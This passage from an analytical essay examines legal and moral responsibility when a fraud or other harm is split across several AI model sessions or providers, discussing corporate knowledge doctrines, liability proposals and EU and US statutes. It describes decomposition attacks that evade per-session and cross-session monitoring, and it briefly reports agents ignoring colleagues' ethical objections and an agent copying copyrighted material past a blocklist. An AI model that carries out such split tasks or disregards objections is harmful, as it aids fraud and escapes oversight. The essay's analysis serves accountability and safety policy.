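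Thompson's main example of what goes wrong is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and attributed the government's failure to causes such as a lack of imagination. It wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reader who wanted to prevent a repetition couldn't tell which jobs to redesign. One of its two chairs said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson concludes that a body with such close ties to the political parties was the wrong one for the task. The commission on the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which consisted mostly of independent experts, traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

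Still, Thompson admits that after investigators have assigned every fault to somebody, the disaster may be far worse than anything those people did. The fault may lie in the design of the organisation, but looking for its designers can raise the problem of many hands again, because many people may have shaped the organisation over decades, and those who knew about a defect often had no power to correct it.

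Thompson proposes appointing specific people to oversee the organisation's design and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contributed to it. This doesn't show who was responsible for the last disaster, and it works only if they have enough information and independence to do the job.

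### One planner, or nobody who knows

A decomposition attack doesn't create a responsibility void, because its planner meets Braham and van Hees's conditions for responsibility however many models do the work. The planner acts deliberately, helps cause the harm and could easily have done something else. A provider that ignored obvious warning signs may also be at fault, but that doesn't reduce the planner's fault.

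The prize fraudster's translator also helped cause the fraud and could have refused the job, so the only possible excuse is not knowing what the job was for. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) isn't much help with this, because its formal theory assumes that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions. List's condition is more useful. The translator had reasonable access to the truth if a simple question or a quick search would have revealed it. A model given one piece of a task can also ask a question, but often only the planner can answer it, and the planner can lie. This would usually excuse models even if they were capable of moral responsibility.

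Models that work in separate sessions for one planner are not a group agent, because they have no common goals and no procedure for combining their judgements. They are more like List's pedestrians than a company. Their combined work looks purposeful, but the planner's beliefs and goals completely explain why.

A designed team of agents may be different. List mostly compares companies with single AI systems, and notes that research on multi-agent systems has paid less attention to whether a whole system can become an agent. But List's conditions don't depend on what an agent is made of. Suppose three models vote on whether some customer records are anonymous and whether a client is entitled to them, and the system sends the records if each question gets a majority of yes votes. Their votes could follow the same pattern as the three judges', and the system would send the records even though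 two of the models thought it shouldn't. Strategic voting is a poor remedy, because developers want models to report honestly what they find. However, a person chose the voting rule and could have chosen a safer one.

The teams that wrote the sepsis program had a manager, a common goal and a division of labour, so they came closer to being group agents than a planner's scattered sessions do. But individual agents failed to test the program or fix the problems they noticed, and these failures seem to explain much of what went wrong, so there is less need to treat the team as an agent in its own right. Even if a team were a group agent, it would also need a reliable way to respond to moral objections before it could be fit for blame. In the business experiments by Shen and colleagues, some agents raised ethical concerns by email and the others ignored them. A team that works like this has no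 reliable way to respond to a moral objection, even from one of its own members.

Teams of models also differ from companies in who can share the blame. A company is made up of people, whereas people usually only design and deploy an AI system. List therefore looks for people who knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it, and accepts that their combined responsibility may still fall short. In the example of the leaked customer records, neither agent had information about the whole task, but whoever set up the two agents could have read both sets of instructions. A company that runs both agents can follow Thompson's advice and put a particular person in charge of how they work together, but if the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint that person.

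## Legal proposals for harm spread over several AI systems

No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI provider is liable when someone splits a harmful task among its sessions, or between its model and a competitor's. Legal scholars have begun to propose answers. How much their proposals add to existing law depends on whether one planner, one provider, or several unconnected providers had the pieces of the task.

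### One planner and several tools

If one person plans the harm and the models only carry out pieces of it, criminal law already covers the planner. An innocent agent is someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. A poisoner who gives an unsuspecting nurse a fatal dose to administer is guilty of murder, and the nurse is not. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite the US federal version of this rule, which punishes a person who wilfully causes such a crime as if they had committed it directly. They regard an AI system as a perfect example of an innocent agent, since it has no legal standing and can't have mens rea.

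In the prize fraud, only the fraudster intends the fraud, and the law treats the work of the translator, the designer and the mailing firm as the fraudster's own. A prosecutor therefore has to examine only the fraudster's state of mind and doesn't have to combine what different people knew. The number of sessions and providers makes no difference. It also shouldn't matter if an open-weight model divided up the work and the fraudster never looked at the pieces, as long as the fraudster intended the fraud.

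The fit isn't perfect because the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, refers to an innocent "person", and an AI model isn't one. But a court could treat the model as a tool, like a forger's printer, and reach the same result.

Being able to convict the planner helps little if the police can't find them or if they work for a foreign government. The doctrine also doesn't apply when nobody planned the harm. In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't intend this and nobody can sue the agents, so anyone looking for a responsible party has to consider the companies behind them.

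### Whether a provider knows what is in its logs

Suppose one provider handled every piece of the prize fraud and still has the three sessions on its servers. Like the bank whose tellers each knew of one $5,500 withdrawal, the provider has the information, but perhaps nobody has connected it. Its task is also harder than the bank's, because it has millions of sessions and nobody has told it which three belong together.

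A more basic obstacle is that the collective knowledge doctrine adds up what a company's employees know, so it has nothing to add up if no employee has read the sessions. Diamantis points out in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that algorithms aren't employees and don't have mental states that a court could attribute to the company. Companies that replace employees with algorithms can therefore escape liability for the same behaviour, which gives them a reason to automate before the technology is ready.

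In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis proposes a remedy based on the philosophical theory that a mind includes any outside system that gives thought enough help, such as a card index or a calculator. A company's mind would then include the algorithms it thinks with. Under this proposal, a court would treat a company that uses algorithms to do employees' jobs as having the same mental states as a company that behaved the same way through employees.

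Parity has mixed results when applied to a split task. If the provider were an agency whose three employees each did one job for the fraudster and never spoke to each other, the agency would know about the fraud only if the court was willing to draw the conclusion that none of the three had drawn. Parity gives the same answer for the AI provider, so it treats software like people but doesn't resolve the problem of divided knowledge. The result would be different if a cross-session monitor had connected the three jobs and sent an alert that nobody opened. The monitor would correspond to an employee in the agency's fraud department who had worked out what was going on, and American courts would readily attribute that employee's knowledge to the agency. By parity, the AI provider would also know about the fraud, even though no person did.

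A later proposal, *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), would hold a company responsible for any algorithm it substantially controls and benefits from, as if the algorithm were a human employee. A provider seems to meet both conditions for its own model. But the provider still wouldn't be liable for the prize letter, because a human translator who suspected nothing would have committed no crime that a court could attribute to the employer.

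### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, wants to replace the question of what a company knows with a measurement of how quickly and reliably it could find out. Each method that the company could use to check a claim gets a score:

s = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

T is the time the method takes on average, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the chance that the method gives a wrong answer. The company's score is that of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the claim if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The error can come from failing to find the records, misrepresenting them or misjudging them. If these three errors are independent,

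1 − ε = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider can have a model search one account's sessions for signs of a fraud. The search takes one hour and the reference time is ten hours. The model fails to find the relevant sessions 10% of the time, never misrepresents them, and misjudges them 5% of the time. The score is

s = 1 / (1 + 1/10) × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

With a threshold of 0.7, the provider counts as knowing about the fraud. If the fraudster had used several accounts and the search missed the relevant sessions half the time, the score would fall to 0.43, and the provider wouldn't count as knowing.

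Perrier's demonstration compares two imaginary firms searching 62 documents. On one question, both found the right documents and made no errors. The firm with a keyword search took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, while the firm with a modern AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. The threshold was 0.7, so only the faster firm counted as knowing the answer. These scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds, so even a flawless search fails if it takes longer than 4.3 seconds. A judge seems unlikely to decide a case on that basis. A longer reference time would fix the example, but somebody would have to choose it, and the choice could determine who is guilty.

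The other difference between the firms, their search method, is more persuasive. Some of the incriminating documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. On two of the four questions, the keyword search missed the relevant documents and scored zero, while the AI search found them. A company that relies on keyword search when AI search is cheap has a weak excuse for not knowing what its documents contain.

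Rare events cause a more serious difficulty. If one session in 100,000 belongs to a fraudster, a monitor that always reported no fraud would be right 99.999% of the time and would take no time to run. If the error rate were calculated over all sessions, this monitor would score almost 1, and the provider would count as knowing that every fraudster was innocent. The formula also starts with a particular claim to check, but much of the difficulty in a split task lies in suspecting that these three sessions, out of millions, are related.

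Perrier also translates several legal standards into these terms. Constructive knowledge, in the second row of the table, is what a company ought to have known. The examples in the last column apply the tests to an AI provider.

| Standard | Test | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a reliable check | A monitor connected the sessions and reported a fraud |
| Constructive knowledge | A quick, reliable check was available, but the company didn't run it | The provider had a cross-session monitor but never used it on business accounts |
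| Wilful blindness | The company deliberately avoided a cheap and nearly certain check | A manager told staff not to open alerts about a large customer |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a check that it knew to be unreliable | The provider's own tests had shown that its monitor missed most split tasks |
| Negligence | The company lacked the systems to stay informed about important risks | The provider never tried to connect sessions |

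The most important distinction for an AI provider is probably between wilful blindness and negligence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which Perrier cites, the US Supreme Court required a fact to be highly probable and the defendant to have taken deliberate action to avoid learning it. Every large provider can be sure that some of its users are criminals, but that doesn't make it highly probable that any particular account belongs to one. A provider that doesn't buy a better monitor is also usually trying to save money rather than to avoid learning about crimes. A manager who tells staff not to open alerts is in a much worse position, because the alerts concern a particular customer.

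The boundary between constructive knowledge and negligence is less clear. By definition, a company's score depends on the methods available to it. Yet one of Perrier's examples is a bank that never built a modern system for detecting money laundering, although its competitors had such systems and it had the data and staff to build one. If "available" includes whatever a company could have built, a provider's constructive knowledge could grow whenever a competitor improved its monitor.

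### Two providers with no common employer

Suppose the fraudster gets the letter from one provider's model and the letterhead and payment page from another's. The collective knowledge doctrine would let a court combine what employees know within each provider, but not across the two providers, because no company employs both groups.

This limit makes sense because the doctrine is usually justified on the grounds that a company decides how to divide information among its staff and could arrange for them to share it. Here the fraudster divided the information, and neither provider has a right to read the other's records. If a court combined the records anyway, it would convict each provider based on records the provider could not lawfully see.

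Diamantis's proposals don't remove this limit. They extend each company's mind to its own algorithms, but the first provider doesn't control the second's model or benefit from it. Perrier's formula has the same limit. A provider can't find the half of the task that is on another company's servers, however good its search is, so the error rate is 100% and the score is zero. Even if the first provider could request the missing records and got them in 20 hours, the score would be at most 0.33 with the ten-hour reference time.

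Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph in which the points are people, companies and AI agents, and the arrows show who influenced whom. The court then doesn't have to look for a single place where the knowledge comes together. Each arrow gets a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on whether the action gave the AI system a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the safeguards were reasonable. Since the AI agents can't be liable, the court follows the arrows back through them to the people and companies that developed, fine-tuned, deployed or used them.

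In the CreatorBot example, the developer's arrow is heavy because the developer had rewarded the agent mainly for collecting data quickly, had not acted on copyright warnings in the agent's own logs, and had relied on a list of blocked websites that was easy to get around. The arrow from a user who made an ordinary request is light, but it would be heavy if the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

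For the fraud split between two providers, the graph would have heavy arrows from the fraudster to both models. The arrows from the providers would probably be light, since neither could have foreseen a fraud from an ordinary-looking request. This seems the right result, and it is reached without adding up what the providers knew. The method is less helpful when there is no fraudster. If one company's agent copies customer records into a folder and another company's agent publishes them, every arrow may be light. The weights are judgements rather than quantities, and the proposal has no rule for deciding whether two light arrows equal a moderate one. Mukherjee and Chang also expect that the graph will have to be extended for platforms where thousands of agents influence one another. They suggest adding the platform's operator as another point, because allowing agents to interact without moderation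 is a decision about safety.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt thinks these rules can guide new ones for AI, but doesn't claim that they apply to AI directly. They are most useful for chains of delegation. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or with the consent of the principal (the person the agent works for), and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If one company's AI agent hands a job to another company's agent, similar rules could settle who authorised the second agent and who should have supervised it. They would not link two models that a fraudster uses separately, because neither model appointed the other.

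Kolt also draws on earlier scholars to point out that under agency law, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt would instead consider each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for the damage. In the prize fraud, the first criterion might place responsibility on the provider that received the letter, because the letter mentions the fee, while the second would place it on the richer provider. Kolt doesn't explain how to weigh the two if they conflict, and a rule that relied heavily on resources could make the largest companies pay for harm they had little chance of preventing.

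### Joint liability and reporting

Victims may care more about who will compensate them than about what either provider knew. Under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, two companies whose negligence causes a single injury can be jointly liable. In some American states, the victim can then recover the full amount from either company without working out how much of the damage each half of the task caused. The company that pays has to recover the other's share itself.

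But joint liability only divides the bill between companies that are already at fault. Mukherjee and Chang describe the judge Learned Hand's classic test of negligence, under which a company is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that linking sessions would cost each of two providers $5 million a year. If only one did it, it would see half of each split task and prevent nothing. If both did it and compared their results, they would prevent losses expected to average $20 million a year. Together they would spend $10 million to save $20 million, which is clearly worthwhile. But each provider on its own would spend $5 million to save nothing, so neither is negligent by this test. To reach a different result, a court would have to hold that the providers had a duty to cooperate.

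A claim that the providers helped the fraudster would probably fail as well. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by allowing Islamic State to use their services, because the companies hadn't knowingly given substantial help with the attack. A provider that answered one ordinary question about letterheads has an even better defence.

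European law is somewhat more favourable to victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The victim must still show that each product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the pensioners.

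A duty to report could bring the pieces together without making either company guilty. Banks must already report customers they suspect of splitting up cash transactions, and AI providers could send similar reports to a public body that covers the whole industry. But a provider would have to find its own piece suspicious before it could report it. If two providers each reported 1% of 10 million daily sessions, the body would receive 200,000 reports a day, with 10 billion possible pairs between the two companies. A narrower duty to share the details of confirmed frauds, so that other providers could search their own records, would be more practical. This would often come too late for the first victims but might protect later ones.

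### The incentive not to link sessions

*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) explains that the monitoring that helps a company stop misconduct can also give it the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct an offence. A provider whose model supplies the letterhead for a fraudulent letter commits no crime if it doesn't know about the fraud. If its monitor has already linked the request to the letter, supplying the same letterhead may be knowing assistance. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't refuse every user who triggers an uncertain alert, and any alert it dismisses may later become evidence against it.

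The law could compensate by reducing the penalty for companies that monitor well. Let p₀ be the probability that a court holds the provider liable if it doesn't link sessions, and p₁ the probability if it does. If F is the penalty and d is the reduction, linking is legally no riskier when

p₁ × F × (1 − d) ≤ p₀ × F

or d ≥ 1 − p₀/p₁. If linking raised the probability of liability from 1% to 5%, the reduction would have to be at least 80%, before counting the cost of the monitor. Linking might instead prevent so many crimes that p₁ was lower than p₀, and then no reduction would be necessary. Diamantis cites an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that US sentencing guidelines don't reduce penalties enough when a company's own policing makes the authorities much more likely to catch it.

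Some of the proposals could strengthen the incentive. In Perrier's formula, adding a better search method can raise a company's score but never lower it. Mukherjee and Chang would hold developers responsible for risks that their own systems detect, with a higher duty for systems that make better predictions. This is reasonable when a warning is clear, but if a monitor wrongly flagged 100,000 harmless sessions a day, its owner would have to answer for those warnings too.

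Providers do link sessions despite this, evidently because they want to protect their reputations, stop competitors from copying their models, and help customers find stolen accounts. The legal risk could still influence how they design their monitors. OpenAI's planned system for business customers will tell OpenAI only the category and severity of a risk. This protects the customers' privacy, but it also limits what anyone can later accuse OpenAI of having known. A court might find it difficult to tell whether a company chose such a design to protect privacy or to avoid knowing about harm.

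One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that take specified precautions. Mukherjee and Chang propose that a developer could defend itself by showing that it had strong safeguards and followed recognised standards, and that it wouldn't be liable for unforeseeable harm. They think this would also help insurers, which could charge less for well-designed systems. A statute could go further and say that linking sessions is never proof of knowledge if the provider reviews serious alerts within a set time. But companies might do only what the rule required. Diamantis quotes a complaint that some corporate compliance programmes are "hollow facades", and a provider with such a programme would still be protected from its victims' claims.

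Lawmakers could instead require providers to monitor across sessions, so that providers couldn't choose not to look. Ordinary users would have more of their conversations stored and more of their requests mistakenly refused. The requirement would also burden small providers that can't afford a large compliance department. Compliance is already expensive in other industries. According to Diamantis, American companies spend about as much on it as cities spend on policing, and JPMorgan has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents. A duty to monitor would also push some attackers towards open-weight models, which no provider can monitor.

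Under a negligence standard, the provider would be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to connect the pieces, whether or not it knew about the fraud, so it would gain little by staying ignorant. In *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarises an earlier version of his argument, Diamantis objects that current doctrines apply in the same way to every corporation, although the costs and benefits of compliance differ. With a more flexible standard, a court could expect the maker of a frontier model to link sessions without expecting the same of a small firm that runs a recipe app.

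This would also have drawbacks. After a fraud, the letter, the letterhead and the payment page obviously belong together, and a jury may struggle to imagine how they looked among millions of other requests. Negligence is also a poor substitute for knowledge where a law deliberately requires more than carelessness, as many criminal laws do and the civil False Claims Act did in SAIC's case. Negligence seems better suited to ordinary claims for compensation, where the main question is who should pay.

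### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Providers that follow the code must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, and monitoring inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. These providers therefore have reason to consider split tasks in these areas, but the code doesn't expressly require them to link sessions or compare records with competitors. An ordinary prize fraud probably wouldn't qualify as a systemic risk.

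The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". A provider might therefore have to report an incident in which its model did only part of the work, if the harm was serious enough. The Act also has rules on monitoring, human oversight and foreseeable misuse, which Kolt discusses, as do Mukherjee and Chang. Those rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants, and do not yet apply.

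California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to mentioning jointly produced harm. It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The model need not cause the harm alone, but the law expressly excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

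The law also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could matter more, because each piece of a split task might meet that description even if nobody had ever published the combination. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that never connects the pieces may never discover anything to report, so the deadline doesn't counter the incentive not to look.

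New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a 72-hour deadline for reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law expressly requires providers to link sessions, and neither gives the victims of a split task a right to sue.

The nearest court decisions concern harm from a single AI system. Mukherjee and Chang discuss *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a housing discrimination case about an algorithm for screening tenants. In 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims against a landlord that had used the algorithm, and held that landlords can't hand over their legal duties to another company. The algorithm's maker later settled, which ended the case. The case suggests that a court can examine two companies' contributions to the same harm separately. But the landlord had chosen the algorithm and knew what it was for, whereas two providers whose models each carried out half of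 a fraud may not know that their work is connected.
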